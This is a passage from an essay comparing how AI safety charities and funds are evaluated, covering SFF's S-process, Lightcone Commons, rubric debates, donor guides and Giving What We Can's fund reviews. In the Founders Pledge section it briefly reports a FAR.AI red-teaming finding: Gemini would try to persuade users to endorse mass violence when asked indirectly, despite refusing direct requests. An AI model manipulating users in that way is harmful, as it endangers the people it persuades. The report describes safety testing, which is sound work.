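| Laboratory, first block | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Laboratory, second block | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Policy group, first block | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Policy group, second block | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Ada goes first and gives a block to the theory project, which she rates at 10. Ben gives one to the laboratory, which he rates at 9. On her second turn, Ada rates a second block for the theory project at 4, a second for the laboratory at 5 and a first for the policy group at 6, so she chooses the policy group. Ben then rates a second block for the laboratory at 7 and a second for the policy group at 6, so he chooses the laboratory. The laboratory receives $500,000 in total, and the theory project and the policy group receive $250,000 each.

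If the funder had used the averages, the four best blocks would have been the laboratory's two (8 and 6) and the policy group's two (7 and 5.5), and the theory project would have received nothing. Under the S-process, the theory project gets $250,000 even though Ben thinks it is worthless. Giving Ben more weight doesn't change this as long as Ada has any money to allocate. If Ben had three blocks and Ada had one, she would still spend hers on the theory project.

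Some funds have averaged their evaluators' scores. Before the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average was above a threshold, which at one point was 2.9. At that threshold, an application that received +5 from one manager and 0 from another failed, because its average was 2.5.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that its system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the resulting list doesn't represent the group's average opinion. The 2025 figures are consistent with this. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks, and 30 of the 88 recommendations came entirely from a single track. PIBBSS, a research group, got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness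 Track. SFF gives the amounts by track and not by person, so the list doesn't show how many of the Freedom Track's three recommenders were excited about PIBBSS.

SFF also gives some weight to the average of all the recommenders' curves. A simulated participant in its software, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, allocates money according to that average. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. PIBBSS got nothing, perhaps because the Freedom Track had already given it as much as it could use, so the average recommender may still have valued it.

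A drawback of the method is that no recommender can veto a grant. The result of the example would be the same if Ben thought the theory project was harmful rather than just worthless. In a real round, he could argue against the project in the meetings or publicly disendorse the recommendation. At least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, in 2025, but it stayed on the list with $667,000, and only the funder could have stopped the grant.

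The result can also depend on how an applicant asks for money. In 2025 applicants could choose to receive some of it as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if other donors give too. The algorithm gave these applicants an advantage by counting the outside money as part of the pledge's value. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest matching rate, at which SFF adds 25 cents to each outside dollar. To collect its full pledge of $696,000, it had to raise about $2.8 million from other donors.

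Many recommenders work in the field they judge. Two members of the 2025 Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was recommended for $1,607,000 in that round, but only $46,000 came from the Main Track, so their own votes can't explain most of it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, got $1,311,000, nearly all of it from the Main Track.

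The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't publish its recommenders' curves, but it lets each recommender publish their own. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what the recommenders would have funded with more money than Tallinn provided. This partly answers the worry about adverse selection, since other donors can see that a project still has supporters after the round ends.

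### The 2026 round

SFF's main round in 2026 had two funders, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and again had three tracks. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that SFF created the Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024 for projects that serve those two values, and that each has its own recommenders. The Main Track has a wider purpose and was supposed to have the most money. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the Main Track would distribute $10 million to $20 million with six recommenders.

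The table compares SFF's estimates with what the recommenders proposed, in millions of dollars. Manifund reported the 2026 results.

| Source of recommendation | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | 3.58 | none | 10.40 |
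| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The Freedom Track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended almost eight times the top of its estimate and more than twice as much as the Main Track. SFF had kept the estimate at $2 million to $4 million even though the track far exceeded it in 2025. SFF's estimates have long been cautious. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists 11 rounds from 2019 to 2024. None distributed less than SFF had estimated, and most exceeded the top of the range.

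A result can exceed the estimate even if the algorithm worked, because the funders decide how much to give and whose advice to follow. Tallinn's share of the 2026 total was $34.10 million, almost exactly what SFF recommended to him in 2025, so Moskovitz's $29.03 million accounts for all of the growth. The Freedom Track's share is harder to explain. The funders presumably valued its recommenders' advice more than SFF had expected, but an outsider can't confirm this without the funders' curves.

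The track totals are also a poor guide to what the money is for. Recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks so often in 2025 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund called the distinctions less meaningful. The Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million that year, while all applications aimed at freedom, including those that also aimed at fairness, got $11.82 million from all sources combined. The $31.22 million in 2026 is therefore the amount one small group of recommenders directed, not the amount spent on freedom.

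A more serious problem with the round was that Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, did not carry out all of the recommendations. In September 2026 its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said that the round's process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He acknowledged that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. The company said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work likely to inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

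SFC also set up an advisory panel of nine participants for proposals whose benefits and harms were in dispute. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. According to SFC, the panel has no decision-making power, and earlier messages wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. SFC has named four participants: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The first three were among SFF's recommended grantees in 2025. They know the field well, but the organisations they were asked to assess may compete with them for the same money.

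On 3 October, three days after announcing the results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth. Its stated reason was that it had since learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. The year before, SFF had recommended $258,000 for his research through the same procedure.

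These decisions limit what one enthusiastic recommender can achieve. The S-process lets a recommender support a project that everyone else dislikes, but SFC can refuse to handle the grant and the funders can refuse to pay it. A funder may have good reasons to refuse money to someone who advocates violence, but applicants and recommenders need to know such rules before the round starts, and Ashkie's statement suggests that in 2026 they didn't know them. SFF hasn't published how many applications were unfacilitated, so outsiders can't tell how far the final list of 115 grants differs from the recommenders' choices.

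### Lightcone Commons and grantmaking.ai

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, aims to offer nearly everything the S-process does while taking less of applicants' and evaluators' time. SFF's main round took more than five months from the application deadline to the results. Lightcone Commons planned a two-month first round and hopes to hold a round every month.

Some people on the platform, called direct grantors, can also make grants immediately and on their own. The platform repays them from the first money the next round allocates to the same project. If the evaluators allocate nothing, the grantor presumably isn't repaid, so the arrangement tests each grantor's judgement against the evaluators'.

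Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, or less if they give large amounts. Lightcone Commons keeps 3% and the evaluators get 2%. On the $45 million the platform expects from its first round, the evaluators' share would be at most about $900,000, or $60,000 each if all fifteen took part equally. The fee pays for work that people might otherwise do badly or not at all, but it also means evaluators earn more when funders give more.

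The platform adds less independent judgement than you would expect from the number of evaluators. Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF recommenders in 2025, and Habryka is an evaluator on the platform he launched. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both SFF and Lightcone Commons. A project that failed to convince these people once may have to convince some of them again.

Lightcone Commons expected recommendations from its first round around 23 October. Manifund found that by 1 November it had not published a list of grantees or a final total, although the round seemed to be over. Manifold Markets, a prediction platform, had announced that Lightcone Commons funders had decided to give it $275,000. One grant doesn't show how well the new procedure works, and a comparison with SFF will require the full list.

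grantmaking.ai used its first $1 million for a simpler experiment. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which large funders often find too small to be worth evaluating, and aimed to decide within weeks. It also promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public. Partway through the round, Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* listed 26 paid or pending grants worth $797,450. They included $25,000 for a study of what makes a model's written reasoning a faithful account of how it reached its answer, $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher working on ways to verify how companies train AI models, and $27,000 for the AI safety community in Argentina. The finished round reportedly drew 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6%.

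The page also shows how much can depend on one reviewer. Comments on six of the 26 grants cite Gavin Leech's recommendation as the reason for funding. His role resembles that of the enthusiast in the S-process, but here the page names him and links to the recommendation. If the rejected applications stay online too, an outsider can compare them with the successful ones and look for good projects that the reviewers missed. Coefficient Giving's database doesn't allow this because it contains only grants.

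### The dispute over written criteria

CAIP's director published the group's rejection letters as part of a long attack on how AI safety funders make decisions. In June 2025 he argued that the five largest institutional funders at the time should have used written scoring rubrics instead of informal, subjective judgement. He had a clear stake in the matter, since Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Macroscopic had all declined to fund CAIP, and it had shut down for lack of money. He also thought the field spent too much on research and too little on political advocacy, which was CAIP's own work.

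He had seen the alternative during five years of helping to run funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Evaluators there scored applications against published criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored qualities that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the final scores. Applicants could largely work out whether they would get money again.

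By contrast, he wrote, he never learned how many meetings with officials or changes to draft laws Open Philanthropy expected from a group with CAIP's budget of about $2 million. Longview told him that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors already could not fund all the opportunities it considered better. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. SFF forwarded anonymous comments from its recommenders, one of whom admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington had said. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research programmes, also complained about the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and said that Apart had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts.

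He proposed that funders list their criteria, weight each one and score every application. Staff could still overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He thought the system would make it harder for a grantmaker to favour a project just because it felt familiar, and would show applicants what to aim for. It would also be cheap. Open Philanthropy was spending more than $100 million a year on AI governance, and he estimated that half a percent of this would pay for a couple of full-time staff to write and explain the rubrics.

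He sent the funders a draft a week before publication. Several people corrected details, but he said none of the corrections affected his main point. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. The homelessness programmes show that the claim about formal criteria is wrong. The point about different principles is a better answer, because a single rubric would remove some of the disagreement the fund wanted. Another manager there had once suggested comparing projects in microdooms, but now thought these were so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses.

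Another grantmaker worried that applicants would aim for the score instead of the goal. For example, a group that earned points for meetings with Congress could arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff. CAIP's director replied that a rubric can also score the quality of meetings, and that few groups would bother to cheat a detailed rubric for a $1 million grant. Even if that is true of deliberate cheating, a group can drift towards whatever earns points without intending to deceive, especially if its survival depends on the next grant.

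The comparison with homelessness services is also limited because giving a homeless person an apartment achieves much of the programme's goal, while a meeting with an official is only an output. CAIP's director himself stressed that AI safety funders get very little feedback about which outputs reduce risk. Nobody knows how many points a meeting should earn compared with a research paper. With a rubric, a funder's staff would have to state their guesses openly and apply them consistently, but the guesses could still be wrong.

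Rubrics are least suited to unusual projects. Their criteria reflect someone's idea of what a good application looks like, so a new kind of project may score badly on most of them. The theory project in the invented example failed when the funder averaged two people's opinions, and averaging scores across criteria can have the same effect. Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game, and would probably have earned few points on a rubric for interpretability research. This is a serious drawback for a funder that expects most of its value to come from a few surprising successes. Letting staff overrule the score reduces the problem, but if they do so for every unusual project, the rubric will mainly affect decisions about ordinary ones.

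The rejection letters are also weaker evidence than CAIP's director suggests. They show that funders told him little, but a short letter can follow a detailed investigation. Open Philanthropy's staff may have carefully compared CAIP with other groups in a document he never saw. Open Philanthropy could settle this without first adopting a scoring system by publishing some of its internal write-ups, including a few for projects it rejected, with sensitive passages removed.

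## Who compares AI safety charities for donors?

Most donors can't read the large funders' internal write-ups, so they need another way to choose between charities. There may soon be many more such donors. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A few people and organisations have published comparisons that these donors could use, though nearly all had too little time to do them well.

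General charity ratings don't help donors much in comparing AI safety charities. Charity Navigator, the best-known American rater, gives charities a score out of 100 and up to four stars. Much of the score concerns finances and governance, such as whether the board is independent, whether an auditor has checked the accounts, and how much of the budget goes to programmes instead of fundraising and administration. A research group's salaries count as programme spending regardless of the quality of the research. Charity Navigator also estimates cost-effectiveness for some charities, but mainly for services with countable results, such as meals from a food bank.

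Donors may also be unable to check the finances of a group that does good research. In 2021 the University of Oxford had apparently barred its Future of Humanity Institute from raising money, and the institute couldn't share its financial information. Larks, the pseudonymous forum writer, said this made it very difficult to investigate the institute as a donor would want to, though he had been very impressed with its research in the past.

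### Reading the research

Larks reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021. He likened his role to GiveWell's and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. He compared what each organisation had produced in the past 12 months with its budget, and checked its reserves against its budget to see how urgently it needed money. For example, GovAI, which studies AI policy, had about $3.5 million in cash in 2021. It expected this to last two to three years and wasn't actively asking for donations.

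Larks based his judgements on the papers themselves and published short comments on many of them. GovAI had looked for lessons about AI in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. Larks doubted that the plan could teach much, because it failed and perhaps neither side was negotiating in earnest. He also questioned a scenario by Andrew Critch in which competition between AI companies leads to human extinction. He wrote that standard economics suggests fierce competition is good for consumers, and that companies under that much pressure couldn't afford to fortify themselves against humanity. These comments let readers see his reasoning and decide whether they agreed with it. Most later comparisons include much less of the reasoning behind their judgements.

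Comparing a charity's output with its budget does little to show what an additional donation would achieve, although the information on reserves helps a little. Larks also covered organisations unevenly. CHAI published so much that he could discuss only a sample, and he pointed out that he would have covered all the work of a small organisation with a single report.

Larks made the final choice by personal judgement. In an earlier edition, he admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". He had subjectively weighed each organisation's productivity against its resources and donated accordingly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did well because it was so productive on a very small budget. Larks also compared organisations' papers with those of the year before to follow their progress, but this did not test whether his own recommendations had turned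 out well.

Larks had once held himself to strict standards on conflicts of interest and criticised others for being lax. By 2021 he had many conflicts himself, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing all of them. He therefore told readers to assume that he could have a conflict with any organisation in the review, but they had no way to tell which of his verdicts to discount.

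*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for drawing conclusions about where individuals might give, which it described as much harder than summarising a year's research. Larks was less sure that the reviews were useful. In the discussion that Eevee started, he said that they had received many votes on the forum, but so had posts that took far less effort. Someone replied offering to pay for the past reviews and to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023, but the series ended with the 2021 edition.

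A later survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, covers research projects across the field, but its authors say that, unlike Larks, they don't mainly aim to direct donations. They suggest that donors consider options such as Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund or the training programme MATS. They think donors already have free access to specialist grantmakers. A donor who takes this advice has to trust a fund's judgement of the research, whereas Larks's reviews had made such trust less necessary.

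### Two attempts to follow GiveWell

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tried to get closer to numerical estimates. For each organisation, he listed questions someone would have to answer to estimate its impact, then answered them as well as he could. He wanted to test how useful this format was for evaluating charities concerned with the long-term future.

He did not end up with estimates that he could use to rank the organisations. That would still have required putting numbers on the remaining uncertainties and converting every organisation's impact into a common unit, such as Larsen's microdooms. The conversion is hard even when the facts are clear. If one charity trains ten researchers and another briefs a parliamentary committee, a donor can't say which did more good without a view on how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe.

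Sempere mostly left out organisations that Larks already covered, to keep the project manageable, so his evaluations are of limited use for choosing between AI safety research groups. He was unusually open about his own reliability. He counted two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in an earlier evaluation of 24 grants, and significant errors in at least three of his ten assessments of prize-winning forum posts. These counts cover published work and include only the errors that he or his readers noticed. In the comments on the 2021 evaluations, he described his feedback to organisations as a sanity check, or as a report of how they look to a relatively sane person.

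Four years later, Manifund considered whether it could do for AI safety what GiveWell does for other charities. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes a 20-hour attempt that began as a study of how much good an extra donation to each charity would do. The author had noticed that GiveWell "learned in public" in its early years and thought this might be worth trying again. The study covered only nonprofits, but there were more than 50, so the author needed a way to narrow the list.

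The usual division between technical and governance work seemed unhelpful, since both kinds of organisation can have the same aim. The author instead divided them by theory of change:

- Guarding work tries to ensure that companies build or release AI models only when it is safe to do so. It includes audits and tests of models as well as campaigns for safety standards or a pause in development.
- Robustness work tries to make the models themselves safe, or to make it possible to use them safely even if nobody enforces such checks.
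- Facilitating work supports the other two.

A donor's choice between guarding and robustness depends on beliefs that no review of charities can settle. Guarding makes more sense for someone who thinks that companies will solve the technical problems if forced to, or that outsiders can achieve little technically. A donor who expects checks to fail against very capable models, or who fears that a change in politics will end them, has more reason to choose robustness. The two can also help each other, because checks may give researchers more time for technical work, and better techniques may make the checks more effective.

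The author looked at robustness work aimed at superintelligent systems, mainly because outsiders find it hard to understand and existing funders seemed to pay little attention to evaluating it. The author treated this research as a separate category because methods that work on current models may fail on much more capable ones. A search found 13 organisations, six of which were publicly seeking donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). All except the Center for AI Safety had fewer than ten full-time staff.

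The study's author was "pretty unsure how to rank" the six and called for better evaluation of them. The table of organisations recorded whether each one accepted online donations, was seeking money, had a page on Manifund and had fewer than ten staff, but it included nothing about the quality of their research. Often a donor had only the organisation's own appeal and the knowledge that other funders hadn't paid for the work. Manifund didn't have the resources to evaluate every organisation itself. The author expected that 100 hours of thought would have led to quite different conclusions.

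More hours might not have been enough, because much of the work in this category is theoretical research about systems that don't exist yet, and only a few specialists can judge it. In 2023, a participant in Eevee's discussion said that detailed evaluations would be very useful to donors but would take a lot of expert time. The participant wasn't convinced that the evaluations would improve on grantmakers' decisions enough to justify that time, but was keen to see a small trial. Manifund's small attempt never reached the expert evaluation that such a trial would have tested.

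The list also partly reflected who used Manifund. Five of the six organisations had sought money there, and the author found Coordinal and Luthien only because they had. The author proposed new features for the site instead of a ranking. Experts could comment under their own names or choose anonymously from short reactions such as "Right idea, wrong team", and organisations could explain why they hadn't found money elsewhere. These features would give donors more opinions, including criticism that people hesitate to publish, but someone would still have to judge how much each opinion was worth.

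### The Big Nonprofits Post

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) is a much longer list for donors. It combines what Mowshowitz learned as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2024 and 2025 with notes on some organisations that hadn't applied. SFF's S-process gave him access to applications and other recommenders' opinions. He worked well beyond the required hours in both years but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

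He names Lightcone Infrastructure as his top choice but doesn't rank the others. He sorts the organisations by cause and gives each a confidence level and a rough funding need: less than $250,000, up to $2 million, or more. High confidence means he knows enough to be sure the organisation is at least a good choice. Low confidence is "still high praise", and often means only that he lacked time to investigate. The levels therefore combine his opinion of an organisation with how much he knows about it. He also prefers some organisations to others at the same level. For example, he gives high confidence to both Timaeus and Simplex, which work on interpretability, but says he thinks more highly of Timaeus.

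Mowshowitz silently leaves out organisations that he considers a poor use of extra money or that he thinks his full opinion would hurt. He also removes any organisation that asks. Others are missing because he didn't know about them or ran out of time. A donor can therefore learn almost nothing from a charity's absence about whether to avoid it.

He favours organisations that influence the AI policies of companies or governments, and unusual technical approaches such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. In the 2025 round he gave low priority to training programmes because he already saw many good projects in need of money. He tells readers to disagree with him and fund only what they think works.

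Mowshowitz relies mostly on other people to judge technical research. He thinks Timaeus has done solid work, but says that he is "not so great at evaluating papers directly". He cites evidence that it has influenced research at leading AI companies, and praise from Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. All three are specialists, but Hubinger is also one of Timaeus's advisers. Mowshowitz also rates Kosoy's own group, CORAL, highly, though he decided not to spend time on its theory. His technical entries are a useful guide to what well-connected people think of a group, which most donors would struggle to find out. They are much weaker evidence about the research than a specialist's published review.

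Some of his evidence is confidential. He says that the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on how organisations make important decisions, helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, and he confirmed this from private information. The claim may well be true, and it would be a better outcome than most groups on the list can show, but readers can't check it.

Mowshowitz also warns donors against asking only what their next dollar will add. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise stop, he argues, an organisation that protects its most important projects will lose donations to one that puts them at risk. He wants donors to reward good past work and to stop making trusted people prove their cost-effectiveness every year. His objection is reasonable, especially for research that takes years, but donors still need to ask what a donation would change. He seems to agree,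 since he omits poor uses of extra money.

He discloses several conflicts of interest. The first two entries on the list are Balsa Research, his own nonprofit, which wants to repeal an American shipping law, and his blog. He serves on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone Infrastructure's former parent organisation, and has known the people at Lightcone for a long time. The Good Ancestor Foundation, which he rates highly, helps arrange funding for his writing. His entry for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) names Malo Bourgon as one of its leaders but doesn't mention that Bourgon was also an SFF recommender in 2025.

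He favours trusting insiders because often only people close to a project can recognise the best opportunities. A donor who knows why others have missed a project has less reason to worry about adverse selection. He thinks employees of AI companies are especially well placed to judge technical research. They probably do know the most about it, but some of the charities that ask them for money also test or criticise the companies in which they own shares.

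Mowshowitz has revised some of his entries since 2024. He raised his confidence in the AI Standards Lab after its work on European rules, and he would have liked to see bigger successes from PIBBSS by now. He says he has lowered the Existential Risk Observatory to low confidence, but the entry's heading still lists it as medium. He also regrets giving the Effective Institutions Project too little in the SFF round. These changes don't test whether the organisations he was most confident about in 2024 did better than the others.

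Mowshowitz did not publish a new edition in 2026, saying in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he hadn't had time to renew the list. He published an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa, to be followed by his views on giving and some top choices, with a focus on Lightcone Commons, where he is one of the paid evaluators. Parts of the 2025 list are already out of date. He wrote there that Timaeus could probably use more than $2 million, but Timaeus has since become part of Resolution, which has a far larger grant.

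### Advisers that make their own grants

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on giving and runs funds. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants together worth about $1.16 million. The reasoning starts from two problems. Regulators now have the power to test advanced AI models but lack the means to do it well, and the institutions that would use the tests could lose political support or duplicate one another's work. For each grant, Founders Pledge explains what the recipient has done, what the money will pay for and why it is needed now.

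The largest grant, $500,000, went to a team at FAR.AI that tests whether AI models will manipulate people. Founders Pledge says the team found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Few charity reviews offer such a specific outcome. The order of events suggests that FAR.AI's work contributed, but Google might have found the problem anyway.

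Founders Pledge doesn't say which other projects it considered or how much good it expects per dollar, so a donor can judge whether each grant sounds sensible but not whether it was better than the alternatives. Founders Pledge also has an interest in making its choices look good, since the page that explains them asks readers to donate. Some of the grants will be easy to check. For example, a $63,000 grant paid for a public dashboard of AI test results, and anyone can see whether it exists and who uses it.

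Longview Philanthropy has published less. Manifund's author found only three of its AI grants on display in 2025, which made its decisions hard to understand, and listed Longview among organisations that publish criteria but no reviews of individual charities. Mowshowitz learned more by hearing a pitch at a conference and looking at Longview's analysis and portfolio. He liked some of its choices and would find the analysis useful, but he worried that Longview would be "too drawn to the central and legible", and he gave it low confidence. Donors who don't pay for advice or attend such conferences have little information for judging Longview.

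Some guides rely mostly on charities' descriptions of themselves. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) summarizes groups that try to build public support for AI safety. The groups wrote most of the summaries, and nobody independently verified the claims. Gates, who once founded such a group, thinks there is probably little time left to slow down AI and argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of the field given its urgency. The guide helps donors find groups they might not have heard of but is much less useful for choosing between them.

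### The same charity, different verdicts

Apart Research appears in three of these sources. Manifund's author listed it as a facilitating organisation that was raising money and gave no opinion. Mowshowitz had low confidence in it and wrote, "I'm not excited but can see it being a good fit for someone else". Founders Pledge gave it $200,000 for a team that would produce the metrics that the European Union's AI Office "needs to act".

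The last two verdicts differ, but both could be right because they concern different work. Apart's application to SFF centred on hackathons, short events at which participants build a project together. Mowshowitz trusted Apart to run them well but doubted that they would produce useful safety research instead of more versions of the same ideas. Founders Pledge paid for a six-month project to test whether AI models manipulate people. A donor to Apart would need to know which activity the money would support.

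The two reviewers agree more about FAR.AI. Mowshowitz gave it medium confidence and wrote, "I've gotten confirmation that they're doing the real thing here", without saying who had confirmed it. Founders Pledge pointed to the Gemini results, which, unlike Mowshowitz's confirmation, are specific enough for an outsider to check. Their positive verdicts appear to rest on different evidence, so their agreement is more informative than if both had repeated the same recommendation.

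They disagree more about the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks from AI and biology. Mowshowitz asked a trusted contact with experience in the British government, who was "a fan" of the centre. He still lowered his confidence in it, partly because the government had changed and partly because he thought the centre's policy requests might be too moderate. Founders Pledge also saw weaker political support for AI safety in Britain, but treated it as a reason to give. Its $100,000 grant pays for polling and communications to defend the country's safety institutions while they are vulnerable. The two have similar information about British politics but differ over whether a campaign can still change the outcome. More research on the centre's past work would only partly settle that.

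Two reviewers gave MIRI conditional verdicts years apart. In the earlier edition of his review, Larks called its work a "long-shot bet" that its view of the situation was correct, but thought the work basically irreplaceable if so. In 2025 Mowshowitz had high confidence in MIRI but told readers to fund it "if and only if this aligns with your model and preferences". Between the two reviews, MIRI dissolved its agent foundations team, and it now mainly argues for an international agreement to halt AI progress. Donors can therefore learn little about its current campaign from praise for its old research.

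Mowshowitz's list doesn't provide the ranking that Manifund's author wanted either. He has high confidence in four of the six organisations that were seeking donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, CORAL and Orthogonal. Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, is the most disputed of the four. He calls it a long shot worth trying, although his sources have become less enthusiastic. In the comments on his 2024 list, one reader said they had stopped following the group after concluding that its members were "extremely confused about basic math". Another replied that Orthogonal had since improved a lot, and that its odd notation mostly just slowed newcomers down. The first reader hadn't followed Orthogonal for more than a year, and neither reader discussed a particular result. A mathematician's published review of one or two of its papers would help donors more than another general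 endorsement.

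## Who checks the funds that donors rely on?

Donors who don't want to choose between charities can give to a fund whose managers choose for them. EA Funds argues that managers hear about small projects most donors would never find, learn from seeing thousands of applications, and can vet and pay each grantee more cheaply than someone acting alone. They can also ask other funders why a project still needs money, which reduces the risk of backing one that others rejected for good reason. This argument comes from an appeal for donations, but the advantages are probably real for anyone without good contacts in the field.

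Donors to a fund still have to decide whether its managers choose well, and they usually see only the projects that got money. Giving What We Can is the main organisation that has examined AI safety funds from the inside and published its conclusions. It asks people to pledge part of their income to charity and recommends where to give it. Before it began investigating evaluators in 2023, it chose which ones to follow by their reputation and by whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors.

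### How the evaluations work

Giving What We Can assesses charity evaluators and grantmakers to decide whose choices to follow. It doesn't assess individual charities, because one research team couldn't cover them all. In 2023 it looked at two evaluators or grantmakers in each of three areas: global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI. It gave priority to those its donors already supported. It asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they would consider relying on after a positive review, and six named Longview Philanthropy. The two it chose to look at for catastrophic risks were the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds ran, and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor.

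Staff began each evaluation by asking general questions and requesting documents. They then identified the questions that would decide the outcome, asked the evaluator to comment on them, and investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. They shared their thinking along the way to avoid surprises. This helps an evaluator correct mistakes, but it also gives the evaluator a chance to talk staff out of a criticism. The work took about ten researcher-days per evaluator on average, including planning, internal discussion and correspondence.

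Giving What We Can first asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities according to some plausible worldview. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard literally. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that Giving What We Can had meant a weaker standard, that none of the options it had evaluated was clearly better when judged in advance.

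Giving What We Can recommends the funds that pass and gives each a share of the money in one of its own funds. For catastrophic risks, this is the Risks and Resilience Fund, which it launched in November 2023. Donors to this fund rely on Giving What We Can to choose which funds receive the money, and on the managers of those funds to choose the projects.

### Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

Giving What We Can had helped to create the fund it was judging. It initiated the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and wrote the launch announcement and grant reports. Partway through the evaluation, it handed the communications to Longview to reduce this conflict of interest. That ended its role in the fund, but its staff were still judging whether their own idea had worked. Townsend counts the fund's close match with the goals of the Risks and Resilience Fund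 in its favour, but the match is unsurprising because the same organisation started both. He also discloses that Giving What We Can and Longview belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

The evaluators saw some private information about every grant the fund had made. For several grants they saw almost all of Longview's internal case for funding, and for the others they saw what Longview had told its donors, which generally left out some considerations. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or grant investigations, along with its procedures and its list of expert advisers. Townsend doesn't explain who selected the six. He saw only one case of Longview rejecting a project after considering it thoroughly, so he learned little about how it rejects applicants.

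The evaluators looked beyond the fund because it openly supported projects that other donors would often have paid for anyway. Suppose someone gives the fund $10,000, and Longview passes it to a think tank that one of its wealthy clients had planned to support. The client now has $10,000 to spend elsewhere, so the gift in effect funds whatever the client supports next. A donor to the public fund therefore also has to trust Longview's advice to its clients. Giving What We Can notes that many of those recommendations are not public. Townsend was confident that Longview coordinated with other funders, although he hadn't checked detailed examples.

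Townsend describes two grants without naming the recipients. One came from the Emerging Challenges Fund and paid for a technical project that another funder had referred to Longview. Longview consulted two well-qualified independent advisers, checked references for the people involved, and made some of the money depend on how the first year went. Townsend looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found none that mattered. But he had no direct experience in that technical area, so although he could follow the argument, he had to trust Longview and its advisers for most of the premises.

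The other grant is better evidence about results. Longview had made it several years earlier, outside the fund, to an organisation the evaluators already knew. Longview had forecast how the organisation would perform on some key measures but never fully checked the forecasts. The evaluators checked them using public information and found that the organisation had performed at or above the expected level. This tests Longview's judgement, but on only one grant.

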